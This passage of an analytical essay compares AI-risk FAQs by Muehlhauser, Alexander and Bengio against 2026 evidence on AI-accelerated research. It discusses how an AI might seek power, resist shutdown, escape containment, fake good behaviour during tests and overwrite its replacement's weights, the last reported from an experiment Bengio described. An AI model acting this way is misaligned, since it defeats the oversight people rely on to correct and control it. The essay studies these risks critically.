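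METR's tasks also favour work that a computer can check. Developers train models on such work by reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards successful attempts. This method is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to appear. METR's researchers added more open-ended tasks in an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). In its full title, they also describe capabilities as "getting harder to measure". In one task, models had to design new evaluations of AI. METR employees considered none of these evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

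Results from inside a laboratory are lower than the trend on METR's chart would suggest. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents, AI systems that carry out work on their own, completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from data of this kind that forecasters have confused performance on tidy tests with performance at work, and that the gap is growing. OpenAI's figures support his claim that agents do worse at work than on tests. They are less clear on whether the gap is growing, since the success rate on the shorter tasks doubled in seven months. Naam, however, bases his case on the length of task that agents complete 80 per cent of the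 time, which grew more slowly.

### AI's part in AI research

Good, Alexander and Bengio all rely on AI speeding up AI research, and by late 2026 outsiders had tried to measure whether it does. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that, on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, the rate was 1.9 times the earlier one (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the speed-up, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of it.

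The estimate warrants caution. Other reasonable analyses gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including models from all developers gave 1.4, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The earlier period may have been unusually slow, and some of the newest data come from models Anthropic has not released. The company also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers must take much of the conclusion on trust. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but thought it "hard to say exactly how much".

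The same investigation is relevant to Alexander's assumption that only thinking takes time. Anthropic employees who used its best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, while the company as a whole was moving about twice as fast. The employees may have exaggerated, and METR gave their answers very little weight. But a researcher who writes code many times faster may also spend the time saved waiting for an experiment to finish. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used economic models to estimate how much Anthropic's eightfold increase in merged code raised a researcher's total output. He estimated that output more than doubled, assuming the code was as good and as concise as before, but some of his colleagues disagree.

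None of this shows a self-sustaining acceleration. People still direct the work at Anthropic, mostly using AI as an assistant, although METR's researchers saw "some signs" that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. Their estimate compares one period with another, so it can't show whether each gain in speed is bringing the next one sooner, as in Alexander's 90 days. A second doubling that took much less time than the first would be evidence of that. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress over the next twelve months, but had little confidence in this. METR's separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, and calls it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

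### Forecasts at the end of 2026

Experts drew very different conclusions from these results. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. In a later post, *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz puts the chance of an AI that can fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent, lower than the estimate from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano considers an AI takeover possible within six to twelve months. Naam thinks data from real workplaces point to much slower progress. Some current forecasters disagree about what to expect next year, whereas the disagreement in Muehlhauser's list was about which part of the century to expect.

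### What events have overtaken

MIRI's eleven predictions are all for 2030 or later, so none has reached its date. But the statement that computers "remain far short of human intelligence" is much less accurate now than when it was written, at least for programming and other work that a computer can check.

AI can clearly now pass a first-grade reading test, which Alexander remarked no AI could do. Progress is also ahead of his illustrative timetable for a moderate takeoff, in which AI reaches the level of a young child in 2047. His argument about warning time has held up better than his scale, which gives each AI a single score somewhere between a rat and Einstein. Actual systems are too uneven for a single score. For example, OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks in monitoring training runs but 25 per cent of tasks in writing the code that serves models to users.

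Bengio's description of what AI lacked in 2023 is partly out of date. Reinforcement learning, which also trained AlphaGo, has brought large gains in mathematics and coding, much as he suggested in 2024 when he proposed combining GPT-4's abilities with AlphaGo's. The failures on METR's open-ended tasks suggest that the abilities he said were missing have arrived unevenly. His range of 5 to 20 years starts in 2028, so it is too early to judge. Many readers in 2023 would have thought it alarmingly short, but it will prove too long if an AI that fully automates research arrives in 2027 and soon leads to superhuman AI.

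The claims about takeoff are still untested. Alexander's timeline of days or weeks and Bengio's of months both begin with an AI that can do the work of the best researchers by itself. According to McCandlish's account of METR's findings, Anthropic's models could not yet make the most important contributions to training on their own in October 2026.

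## How do they answer the claim that a clever machine would do what we want?

Alexander and Bengio both accept that a machine able to outwit every human should also be able to work out what people mean by an order, and Muehlhauser doesn't dispute it. All three answer that an AI acts on the goals it has, which may differ from those its makers intended even if the AI understands the difference perfectly. Most of Bengio's supporting arguments had been in print for years by 2023, although he names few of the people who made them.

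### Understanding a wish and acting on it

Alexander's *Superintelligence FAQ* uses contraception as an analogy. Evolution gave people a desire for sex because sex led to reproduction. People now understand this and use condoms anyway, because they inherited the desire without any attachment to its evolutionary function. Likewise, an AI built to cure cancer could know that its programmers would hate a particular cure and still carry it out.

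Muehlhauser calls the problem "literalness". He says a superintelligent machine will make decisions using the mechanisms its designers built, whatever they hoped those mechanisms would do, and will act only on precise specifications of rules and values. "Maximize human happiness" sounds simple, but philosophers have failed for centuries to explain exactly what it means, and nobody has put it into a form a programmer could use.

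The doubter in Bengio's 2023 FAQ says that a superhuman AI told not to harm humanity would understand our needs and values, so there is no alignment problem. Bengio first replies, as Alexander does, that an AI may understand what we want and still not do it. He then says that a "fundamental issue" is that it is difficult to make sure AI systems understand our intentions and moral values. These replies are hard to reconcile, because he first grants the doubter that the AI would understand us and then says this understanding is difficult to ensure.

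His examples support the first reply. He says societies try to express their intentions in laws, and corporations constantly find loopholes. But a company that exploits a gap in a tax law usually knows what the legislators intended. He also takes an example from Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible*, about fossil fuel companies that deceived the public for decades in pursuit of profit. Those companies did not misunderstand anyone either. His third example is language models, which developers fine-tune on ratings from human annotators. This trains the models to please the annotators and may lead them to deceive.

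Bengio can be read more charitably. He goes on to say that it is hard to guarantee that what we ask of a machine is what "it understands it should do". If he means the objective the machine ends up with, he is writing about how to turn an intention into a goal, and his answer is consistent. He is clearer in 2024, when he traces the problem to our inability to give an AI a complete and formal specification of what is unacceptable.

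### "Cure cancer, and harm nobody"

Alexander asks what a superintelligence would do with the goal of curing cancer. Its makers couldn't list the steps, since if they knew them they could cure cancer themselves. They would have to state the goal and let the AI find the means. If they told it to weigh how much cancer is left, how quickly the plan works, and how likely it is to succeed, a nuclear war that kills everyone would do best on all three. People would reject that plan because they weigh thousands of other considerations, which nobody wrote down for the AI.

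The obvious fix is a rule against killing. Alexander imagines the AI choosing between obeying the rule, with a 50 per cent chance of curing cancer within five years, and deleting the rule, launching the missiles and being certain of success today. If the programmers forbid it to delete the rule, it can build a copy of itself without the rule. If they forbid that too, it can look for gaps in the wording. "Don't kill anyone" might permit it to release a virus that does the killing. "Don't cause anyone to die" would also rule out a real cure, because one of a million people saved will probably go on to commit a murder.

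Muehlhauser's reply to the same suggestion also applies to the cancer example, though he doesn't use it. He begins with Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to injure a human being, and notes that Asimov's stories tended to show how such rules go wrong. He argues that if the designers put a constraint on top of the goal, such as a filter that cancels harmful actions, the AI still has a reason to get around it, so the designers have to outthink a superintelligence. If they make avoiding harm part of the goal, the AI has no reason to remove it, but somebody has to define harm. An AI could prevent pain by rewiring people to feel none, and could prevent frustrated desires by rewiring the desires. Muehlhauser compares a list of forbidden actions to a cake recipe made up only of things to leave out.

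In 2023 Bengio says only that researchers don't yet know how to specify a constraint such as "harm nobody", and that people may give an AI another goal, like military victory, that outranks it. His 2024 essay explains the problem more fully, using G for the main goal (here, curing cancer) and S for the safety instructions (here, harming nobody). Since people presumably write S in ordinary language, it only approximates what they find unacceptable and can be interpreted in more than one way. If the AI can easily achieve G while respecting S, all goes well. If doing both is difficult, the AI has to search for a way, much as lawyers look for the most profitable arrangement that the letter of the law allows. It is likely to find an interpretation of S that the people who wrote it would have rejected.

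Let S* be the interpretation that people intended, and let S₁, S₂ and so on be the others that the wording permits. The search looks for a plan that achieves G and satisfies at least one interpretation. The dangerous plans satisfy some Sᵢ but violate S*. The search is more likely to end on a dangerous plan when fewer plans achieve G and satisfy S*.

Bengio's account is more cautious than Alexander's. Alexander's AI looks for loopholes first and does honest medical research only if it finds none, while Bengio expects loopholes mainly when the honest route is hard. This creates a difficulty for Bengio, because a more capable AI would find the honest route easy more often and so have less need to cheat. Alexander's distinction between closed-ended and open-ended goals resolves the difficulty. "Find the first hundred digits of pi" has an end point, but "find as many digits of pi as you can within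 a year" does not. An open-ended goal never becomes easy, however capable the AI, because there is always more to gain.

### Why a harmless goal might lead to a dangerous one

Alexander uses the digits of pi to show how an AI might come to seek power. Suppose it can calculate a trillion digits in a year on its own computer, or spend a month trying to take control of a supercomputer that is two hundred times faster. Alexander says the attempt would be worth some risk of failure, and we can calculate how much from his numbers. If the AI calculates nothing during that month and then succeeds, it gets 11/12 × 200, or about 183 trillion digits, by the end of the year. If it fails and its owners switch it off, it gets none. On average, the attempt therefore yields more digits than the safe option if its chance of success is above about 0.5 per cent. The AI could calculate even more by taking over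 every other computer in the world and putting people to work building more.

The result depends on the AI caring only about the expected number of digits. Stephen Omohundro argued that AIs with very different final goals would face the same pressure, and both older FAQs rely on his argument. Muehlhauser lists five instrumental goals, while Alexander lists three: self-preservation, keeping one's present goals, and power.

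Bengio tells his doubter that self-preservation may emerge as a "convergent instrumental goal", a term close to Bostrom's name for Omohundro's idea. He lists power, control, greater intelligence and knowledge as other such goals. But he leaves out an AI's subgoal of keeping its current goals, which Muehlhauser and Alexander both include. This weakens his case, because that subgoal would make a mistake in the AI's goals hard to correct. For example, an AI calculating pi would calculate fewer digits if somebody gave it a new task, so it has a reason to prevent that.

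The skeptic in Bengio's FAQ also objects that nobody has solved the problem of training AI to invent its own subgoals. Bengio agrees that much remains unknown about hierarchical reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to divide a task into parts. But he says existing algorithms can already find subgoals, though not the best ones, and that subgoals seem to emerge in GPT-4 without anyone programming them. In 2024 he adds that an AI that takes control of the mechanism delivering its reward, which is called reward tampering, will then have a reason to keep that control, and therefore to keep itself running.

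He also considers whether an AI with such goals might still find it worthwhile to deal fairly with people. He says deals work only when neither side can be confident of defeating the other, and that people could not count on that balance with a superintelligence. *The Problem*, MIRI's 2025 introduction to the danger, contains a similar reply to an argument from economics. According to the law of comparative advantage, even a superior producer can gain by trading with a weaker one. MIRI answers that the law fails when the stronger party gains more by overpowering the weaker, and that people stopped "trading" with horses once they had cars.

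Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, doubts that AI systems will pursue their goals so relentlessly. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) accepts the argument for a utility maximiser, an agent that always does whatever scores highest on one fixed scale of value. Two maximisers can conflict even if their goals are compatible. If one wants everything to be red and the other wants everything to be a cube, red cubes would satisfy both, but the two agents would still compete for the energy to make them. Grace points out, however, that exact maximisation takes more computation than any physical system could perform, so every real system falls short of it.

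Grace calls the systems that fall short "pseudo-agents" and places them on a rough scale, from a thermostat to a system that would build a mining empire to pay for keeping your room at 68 degrees. A household robot could tidy a house using a huge number of if-then reflexes without looking for a strange new way to do it. Grace expects buyers to prefer something well short of a maximiser because they would suffer from its side effects, just as employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways. She adds that long-term scheming requires long-term goals. For example, someone who cares only about winning a timed game of chess should not spend the time raising money for better chess training.

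MIRI replies in effect that useful work will push AI along Grace's scale. To finish a long project, a system must keep finding ways around unexpected obstacles, as the chess program Stockfish does when an opponent spoils its plan. A system that persistent would treat a person who interferes as another obstacle. This is the more pressing of the two arguments because AI can complete increasingly long tasks. But it doesn't refute Grace, because a system might work on a project for weeks and still stop when told to.

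### Whether intelligence brings good goals with it

Bostrom gave the name "orthogonality thesis" to the claim that more or less any level of intelligence could be combined with more or less any final goal. Muehlhauser presents the same idea without the name. He says human minds are a tiny dot in the space of possible minds, so there is no reason to expect a machine to share the motives of humans and other mammals. The thesis is about which goals are possible, not which are likely, and nobody will choose an AI's design at random from the space of possible minds.

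In Q10, Bengio's doubter denies the thesis, citing an argument that nobody can separate the machinery of intelligence from its goals, and that an AI therefore could not have a goal that contradicts a basic instruction not to harm humans. Bengio grants that people can't easily change some of their goals, such as compassion, but he says that a minority ignore compassion and that nearly everyone takes on new goals at work. He adds that AI researchers routinely change the goals of learning machines, which is how a machine can focus entirely on winning at Go.

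The examples of people work well against the doubter, whose claim requires intelligence to bring kind goals, not just fixed ones. The Go example proves less than Bengio suggests, because although researchers choose the reward in reinforcement learning, the trained system may pursue something that was only correlated with the reward during training.

Muehlhauser had raised this difficulty near the end of his FAQ. He says many AI designs have no "slot" for a goal such as being friendly to human interests. His examples include neural networks and reinforcement learning, the two methods behind most current AI. Such a system would acquire some goal as it improved itself, but its designers might find it very hard to predict which one. Bengio makes a similar point in 2024, when he says that engineers don't design an AI's behaviour directly, only how it learns. This problem is more serious than loopholes,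 because wording a goal carefully doesn't help if designers can't put it into the system.

### Goodhart's law and the gorillas

Another of Bengio's doubters is confident that developers need only give an AI a reward function that specifies what we want. Bengio answers with Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A reward may be quite a good measure of what we care about until a capable AI starts to optimise it.

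Muehlhauser's AI that ends suffering by killing everyone is an example, though he doesn't use the name. He also describes an AI that maximises pleasure by rewiring people to be happiest sitting in jars, which would be easier than building a world that satisfies their complicated wishes. Alexander makes the same criticism of Jeremy Bentham's view that morality means maximising pleasure, since surgeons could maximise pleasure by stimulating everyone's brain with electrodes.

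The doubter in Bengio's FAQ also suggests designing AI in our own image. Bengio answers that such an AI would certainly have a goal of preserving itself. It would amount to a new species, similar but not identical to us, and humans have already driven other species extinct because those species' goals differed from ours.

Bengio illustrates unintended harm with an example from Russell. People are driving gorillas towards extinction without aiming to, because other goals, such as profit, matter more to them. Muehlhauser had quoted Yudkowsky's remark that an AI would neither hate nor love you, but "you are made out of atoms which it can use for something ...". Russell's example is more persuasive because it describes something that has happened. The comparison is limited, though, because gorillas did not design humans or choose what to train them on.

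The table sets out where each argument appeared earlier and whom Bengio names.

| Bengio's argument | Earlier version | Person or work Bengio names |
|---|---|---|
| An AI may understand a wish and not carry it out | Alexander, 4.1 | Nobody for this step; then Russell's *Human Compatible* and the 1970 film *Colossus: The Forbin Project* |
| Safety instructions leave loopholes | Muehlhauser, 4.4; Alexander, 5.3 | The international report he chaired |
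| Almost any goal leads to self-preservation and power | Muehlhauser, 4.2; Alexander, 5.1 | Nobody; he refers to "the AI safety literature" |
| Intelligence does not guarantee good goals | Muehlhauser, 4.2; Bostrom | Nobody |
| Optimising a measure spoils it | Muehlhauser, 4.5; Alexander, 5.4 | Goodhart; examples collected by the AI company DeepMind |
| Harm can be a side effect | Muehlhauser, 3.3, quoting Yudkowsky | Russell |

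Russell is the only person in the last column who works on AI safety, and he also commented on the draft of the 2023 FAQ. So where we can document that Bengio borrowed an answer to this claim, he mostly took it from a fellow computer science professor. Omohundro, Bostrom and Yudkowsky had made much the same arguments, but Bengio credits none of them by name.

### How much a small error matters

Bengio says the difference in power between an AI and us is likely to amplify a slight misalignment between our intentions and the AI's objective. People also have differing goals, but most have roughly comparable abilities, and in a democracy many weaker people can join together against a stronger one. Where power is very unequal, the weaker side may do badly. He points out that rich corporations can find more loopholes than poor ones and can also lobby to change the law.

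Grace objects to this in an essay published ten months before Bengio's FAQ. She says people's values differ, and would probably still differ after long reflection, so "human values" covers a range. If an AI's values fall within that range, she argues, a future under its control should be no worse on average than one controlled by other humans. She can't think of any values that are close enough to ours for training to produce them and yet disastrous. She asks whether it would be a catastrophe if an AI had a slightly different concept of justice, or valued satisfaction a little more than joy.

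Grace also challenges Yudkowsky's claim that human value is fragile, which Muehlhauser repeats with his example of an AI that lacks the love of novelty. She replies that leaving out a whole component is a large error. A child drawing a face from memory might forget the nose, but a program trained on photographs rarely does. She suggests that Yudkowsky was imagining the mistakes of a person writing down human values from memory, and that AI that learns from many examples will make smaller ones.

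Muehlhauser also answers the idea of learning from examples, with a parable in which researchers train a machine on 50 photographs of camouflaged tanks and 50 of trees. It classifies another hundred photographs perfectly and then fails on later ones. All the tank photographs came from cloudy days and all the tree photographs from sunny days, so the machine had learned to recognise the weather. An AI might learn morality in the same way, and get every test case right until it has remade the world into something the examples didn't cover. Grace's face program also only imitates its examples, rather than searching for the most face-like image possible, which might not look much like a face.

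Whether power amplifies an error depends on the kind of error. Suppose that each plan open to an AI has a true value and an error, that the AI sees only their sum, and that the two are independent and follow the same bell curve. The plan that looks best out of 1,000 will have a true value about 2.3 standard deviations above average, and the plan that looks best out of a million about 3.4. Half of the apparent gain is error, but the stronger search still finds a better plan. Now suppose that a few plans have enormous errors, as a plan to start a nuclear war would if the AI counted only cancer cases. A search of 1,000 plans may miss them all, while a search of a million will probably find one and rank it first. Bengio's claim holds in this second case, but in the first, greater power improves the outcome despite the error.

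Grace concedes two points that bring her closer to Bengio. She accepts that the incentives society uses to keep many badly motivated people in line would probably work less well on more capable creatures. She also accepts that training might accidentally produce an AI that pretends to have the goals its trainers want, in which case its real goals could be almost anything. Bengio counts severe damage to democracy as a catastrophe, so an AI with ordinary human values that took control of the future would be a disaster by his standard but might not be by hers.

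### Machines that don't take orders literally

The older FAQs are weakest where they claim that machines would take instructions literally. Alexander writes that a computer follows instructions exactly as written, and Muehlhauser says that any superintelligence would do the same. But language models usually interpret an ambiguous request the way the user meant it.

Matthew Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, wrote that people at MIRI should consider alignment easier than they had thought, because GPT-4 gives reasonable answers when asked whether an outcome is good or bad. He expected later models to do this about as reliably as people do. He acknowledged that MIRI never expected AI to lack an understanding of human values, but he disputed its claim that those values would be hard to specify in a form people could use. An AI that merely understands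 our values might lie about them or stay silent, whereas everyone can read GPT-4's answers. Barnett agreed that giving such answers would not make an AI care about them, but it would solve one of two problems that, on his reading, MIRI had called hard.

As evidence, Barnett cites a 2017 talk by Nate Soares of MIRI that discusses the scene in Disney's *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse orders a magic broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. Soares called the scene "pretty realistic" as a fictional depiction of AI, and said the first difficulty was that the broom's objective left out the other things Mickey cared about. Barnett did not expect near-future AI systems to fail dramatically at such a task.

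Soares recalled the older debate differently. In a reply that Barnett quotes, he remembered people arguing that an AI could of course learn about human values by reading Wikipedia and watching some humans, and that the hard part was making it care. Rob Bensinger conceded more, saying that he and Yudkowsky had not predicted that AI would handle language so well so early, and that this changed some of their models of AI.

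One later reviewer called the post extremely important but thought its confrontational tone had made the discussion unproductive. Another thought the whole community had changed its mind between about 2007 and 2023 and was reluctant to admit it. A year on, Barnett regretted his careless wording but kept his view. He wrote that around 2015, people who theorised about AI safety commonly imagined a general AI that would follow one assigned goal to its logical extreme, and that current language models don't work that way.

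Barnett's criticism applies to Muehlhauser's FAQ, whatever MIRI's researchers privately believed. Muehlhauser was right that any machine, including a language model, acts on the mechanisms it has and not on its designers' hopes, but he was wrong to conclude that it would need precise specifications of rules and values. Alexander was less definite. He answers "Maybe" when his questioner asks whether we could simply tell an AI to do what we want right now, which is close to how people use language models today.

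His contraception analogy has also aged better than his cancer example. In the cancer example, programmers state a goal badly and the AI pursues exactly that goal. Evolution selected creatures for reproducing, without anyone stating a goal, and produced creatures that desired sex. That resembles machine learning, in which a training process rewards one thing and may produce a system that pursues another.

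Bengio wrote after the release of GPT-4 and relies less on the idea that machines take instructions literally. His S is an instruction in ordinary language, and the problem arises when the AI searches for convenient interpretations of it. An AI that usually understands what people mean could still search for loopholes when the task is hard enough. So the good behaviour of language models in everyday conversation is strong evidence against Muehlhauser's idea of a literal machine, but only weak evidence against Bengio's argument.

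### MIRI's case in 2025

*The Problem*, which MIRI published on its own site in February 2025 and on LessWrong that August, divides the difficulty in two. *Outer alignment* means choosing the right goal for an AI, and its failures resemble stories in which a wish comes true and ruins the wisher. *Inner alignment* means getting any chosen goal into the AI at all, and MIRI compares failing at this to summoning a demon that doesn't obey. Most of the examples in the older FAQs, including the jars and the digits of pi, are failures of outer alignment.

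MIRI now considers inner alignment the more fundamental problem. It says developers aren't even on course for a "be careful what you wish for" catastrophe, because nobody is close to being able to "make wishes" with a superintelligence. This is because developers grow modern AI through training and don't design its inner workings. MIRI again uses evolution as its example. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, but people came to like sweet and fatty foods, which were a good guide to nutrition until junk food appeared. MIRI expects training to give an AI similar substitutes for the intended goal, and expects them to fail as the AI becomes more intelligent.

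The change of emphasis protects MIRI from much of Barnett's criticism. MIRI says an AI can answer an ethics test as its developers want without having human values, just as a tiger trained not to eat its keeper doesn't share the keeper's wish to live. But the change also makes MIRI's claim harder to test. If an AI with bad goals can behave well, no amount of good behaviour can refute the claim. The evidence would have to come from inside the models, where MIRI says researchers still understand very little.

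MIRI has kept the wish problem as a second difficulty, and other writers do the same. The overview *Why ASI alignment is hard* still includes the "Overly Literal Genie", an AI that does what we said and not what we meant, but treats it as a problem that arises only after people have built a superintelligence that obeys commands. Muehlhauser also put the wish problem second. He called building an AI that keeps a goal at all "perhaps the primary difficulty", though he spent most of his chapter on what the goal should be.

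Ordinary language models provide some evidence of the problem. MIRI notes that training on human ratings already produces flattery and a preference for style over substance, which agrees with Bengio's 2023 remark about pleasing the annotators. These cases of Goodhart's law, with the annotators' approval as the measure, show that a model can interpret its instructions sensibly and still have learned something its trainers didn't intend. They are mild, and don't establish that a more capable system would turn against people.

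### Which values, and whose

Muehlhauser and Alexander both describe an AI that people could safely leave to act on its own judgement. Muehlhauser suggests Coherent Extrapolated Volition, Yudkowsky's proposal for an AI that acts on what a wiser humanity would want. Alexander suggests an AI that shares human morality. Nobody would have to order such an AI to cure cancer, and it might refuse the order if it thought global warming mattered more. It would also refuse to help a general or a head of state take over the world.

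Bengio sets a lower standard than Alexander: a superintelligence should do what its makers want and not attack people. In 2024 he says that nobody yet knows how to ensure even that, let alone how to give a superintelligence morals. Meeting the lower standard would be enough to prevent loss of control. It would not prevent misuse, because an AI that does what its developers intend will serve bad developers too. Alexander's moral AI would deal with both dangers, but it would give control of the world to a machine that nobody could overrule.

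Bengio therefore needs a political solution as well as a technical one. The political part, which he calls the coordination problem, is how to stop any person, company or government from abusing the power of AI, and how to prevent accidents everywhere. If people solved it perfectly, he says, they would not absolutely need to solve alignment, because they could agree not to run any experiment that might create an AI beyond their control. Yudkowsky, too, describes a standard well below Coherent Extrapolated Volition. In an essay that Barnett quotes, he explains that when he calls alignment lethally difficult, he means that existing techniques are not on course to produce even an AI that almost certainly won't kill everybody. He isn't talking about giving an AI exact human values.

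## How do they answer the claim that we could contain the machine, make it a mere tool or switch it off?

If nobody can reliably give an AI good goals, people might still keep it harmless by limiting what it can do. They could cut it off from the outside world, switch it off when it misbehaves, test it before letting it grow more capable, or build it only to answer questions. Muehlhauser and Alexander doubt that such measures would work on a superintelligence. Bengio shares most of their doubts, but he thinks a machine that only answers questions could be safe, and since 2025 he has led an organisation trying to build one.

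### Keeping it in a box

Muehlhauser's FAQ for MIRI gives three reasons why "AI-boxing" will probably fail in the long run. An AI could do its job better with internet access, so its owners will be tempted to let it out. It could also persuade them to do so. And once one laboratory has a superintelligence, others will follow within weeks or decades, and nobody can contain them all. On persuasion, he mentions "preliminary experiments" without describing them, presumably meaning role-playing games in which Yudkowsky, playing a captive AI, persuaded some opponents to release him through typed conversation alone. Games with little at stake are weak evidence about a guarded laboratory, though a superintelligence would presumably be more persuasive than Yudkowsky.

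In the *Superintelligence FAQ*, Alexander uses Hitler, who took over much of a continent with the help of oratory, as a lower bound on what a superintelligent persuader could do. For programming, he uses Satoshi Nakamoto, the unknown inventor of Bitcoin, who made a fortune after posting a design on an internet forum. Both are extreme successes chosen in hindsight, and a great many other orators and programmers failed. The examples show that such successes are possible, but not that intelligence reliably produces them.

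Alexander then supposes that the box works, with the superintelligence in an airtight chamber deep in a cave and only trained security experts allowed to talk to it. He calls this "possibly safe but definitely useless". If the experts ask for a cancer cure, using it means injecting a chemical of the AI's choosing into millions of people, which gives the AI a way to affect the outside world. "Useless" is too strong, because a boxed AI is useful to the extent that people can check its answers without trusting it. A mathematician can verify a proof line by line. Clinical trials would catch a drug that poisons people quickly, though perhaps not one that harms them twenty years later.

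His last argument is that even if twenty responsible teams kept their superintelligences in caves, a twenty-first might be a little less careful. If each team had a 95 per cent chance of containing its AI, independently of the others, all 21 would succeed only about 34 per cent of the time.

Bengio agrees that a boxed AI can influence the people who talk to it. He says air gapping might be one of several protective measures, but points out that companies profit by putting their systems in front of as many people as possible. Hundreds of millions of people already used ChatGPT in 2023, and others were letting Auto-GPT, a program that turns a language model into an agent, act on the internet by itself. Muehlhauser had predicted that owners would be tempted to let a boxed AI out, but ten years later Bengio could say that the companies had never boxed theirs. He adds that an air gap also has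 to keep thieves out, because anyone who copies the AI's code and parameters can run it without one.

In his postscript, Bengio added the question of how a program with no body could threaten anyone. Alexander had answered that a virus could fill the world's computers with pieces of the superintelligence, until it controlled even those that target nuclear weapons. Bengio describes a more ordinary route. Someone who wants a more powerful assistant gives the AI an internet connection and a bank or cryptocurrency account. The AI makes money, for instance by trading, and pays people to do things for it, some of them criminals who needn't know who is paying. Eventually it has them build robots, which it can control without human help. Getting rich by trading may be the hardest step, since the AI would compete with firms that already use very fast programs. But people hire strangers online every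 day, so most of the route requires no new invention.

### Switching it off

Alexander answers that his pi-calculating machine would resist being switched off, because it could then calculate no more digits. Suppose it could produce 100 trillion digits if left on, but sees a 10 per cent chance that someone will switch it off before it starts. It would then produce 90 trillion on average, so it would gain by spending up to a tenth of its computing power to remove that risk. Alexander concedes that the machine can do little to resist while it is safely contained, so his reply works only if containment fails.

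Bengio's answer relies on Oliver Sourbut's *Can't we just unplug it?*, which grew out of a visit to the British Foreign Office, where officials asked Sourbut whether people could just unplug an AI that became too dangerous. He set aside whether the AI would want to survive and talked about the mechanics of shutting down any large system. He lists six properties that make this hard, and says that any one of them can be enough if the system has it to a high enough degree.

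| Property | Why it makes shutdown harder | Example outside AI | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rapidity | The system becomes powerful before anyone can react | Flash floods | Caution in advance; quicker shutdown mechanisms would help a little |
| Imperceptibility | Nobody notices its growing power or its harmful aims | Coups that involve treachery | Tools for understanding how AI models work inside |
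| Robustness | Spare parts or copies keep running | The internet | Unclear |
| Dependence | People would suffer from losing it | Large banks | Avoid relying on unproven systems; plan for their loss |
| Defence | It can fight back, or threaten to | Armies, dangerous animals | Better cybersecurity; smaller weapon stockpiles |
| Expansionism | It copies itself or grows | Invasive plants | Licensing and monitoring of computing power, probably too late once copies spread |

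Bengio repeats five of the six and leaves out defence, though he says that an AI might have a goal of preserving itself. Several of the obstacles arise even without such a goal. Engineers build spare capacity into important software so that it survives a power cut, and customers who depend on a service will object when someone tries to end it. Sourbut expected dependence to cause trouble first, and thought emotional attachment might matter as much as money. He warned against letting people see AI systems as pets, friends or partners. He also asked who the "we" in the question is, since the people who want to unplug a system may not own it.

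This makes Bengio's reply harder to dismiss than Alexander's. A reader who doubts that AI will have goals can ignore the pi machine but still has to answer the points about redundancy and dependence. But Sourbut's obstacles are matters of degree, and people can reduce several of them. His list is a good argument for designing AI systems that people can shut down, but it gives less support to the conclusion that nobody will manage to do so.

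In 2023 Bengio had no experiment to cite in which an AI tried to avoid being replaced, but he described one in a TED talk in April 2025 (*Transcript of The Catastrophic Risks of AI*). After reading that a new version would replace it, an AI planned in its chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out as it works) to replace the new version's code and parameters with its own. Bengio said recent studies had found tendencies toward deception, cheating and, perhaps worst, self-preservation.

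The experiment supports the idea that an AI can arrive at self-preservation without a body or an evolutionary history. It doesn't show how often a model would do this in ordinary use, where it may never face both a threat to replace it and a way to prevent that. It also doesn't settle why the model made the plan. The model may have reasoned as the pi machine would, or it may have imitated the many stories in which a computer refuses to be switched off. Acting on the plan would be a problem either way, but the remedies might differ, since changing the training data would help more against imitation.

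### Testing it first

Alexander imagines an AI of roughly human ability that expects to become superintelligent later. If it tries to seize computers now, it will probably fail, and its handlers will reprogram it. If it does as they ask, they may let it become more powerful, and then it can take what it likes. A dangerous AI therefore has as much reason to behave well as a harmless one. Muehlhauser had made the same point when he wrote that weak AIs could gain by "faking benevolence until they are powerful".

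Suppose that out of 100 AI systems, 50 are harmless, 30 have dangerous goals and show them at once, and 20 have dangerous goals and hide them. A test that catches all 30 reduces the dangerous share from 50 per cent to 29 per cent (20 of the remaining 70). But those 20 are the ones best at deceiving people, and repeating the test won't catch any of them.

Alexander's second reason for distrusting tests is that an AI could pass them without deceit and still become dangerous later. If an AI told to cure cancer is no more capable than a person, it can do no better than ordinary medical research. It may do this work sincerely and still choose nuclear war instead once it is powerful enough to start one. Even a perfect lie detector would miss the danger, because the AI would not change its plans until it became more powerful.

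Feigning good behaviour requires the long-term goals that Grace says scheming needs, since an AI that cares only about its current task has no reason to wait. But the AI needn't recognise tests, because it can behave well all the time until it is powerful. Recognising them would make feigning easier, because the AI would then have to behave well only during tests.

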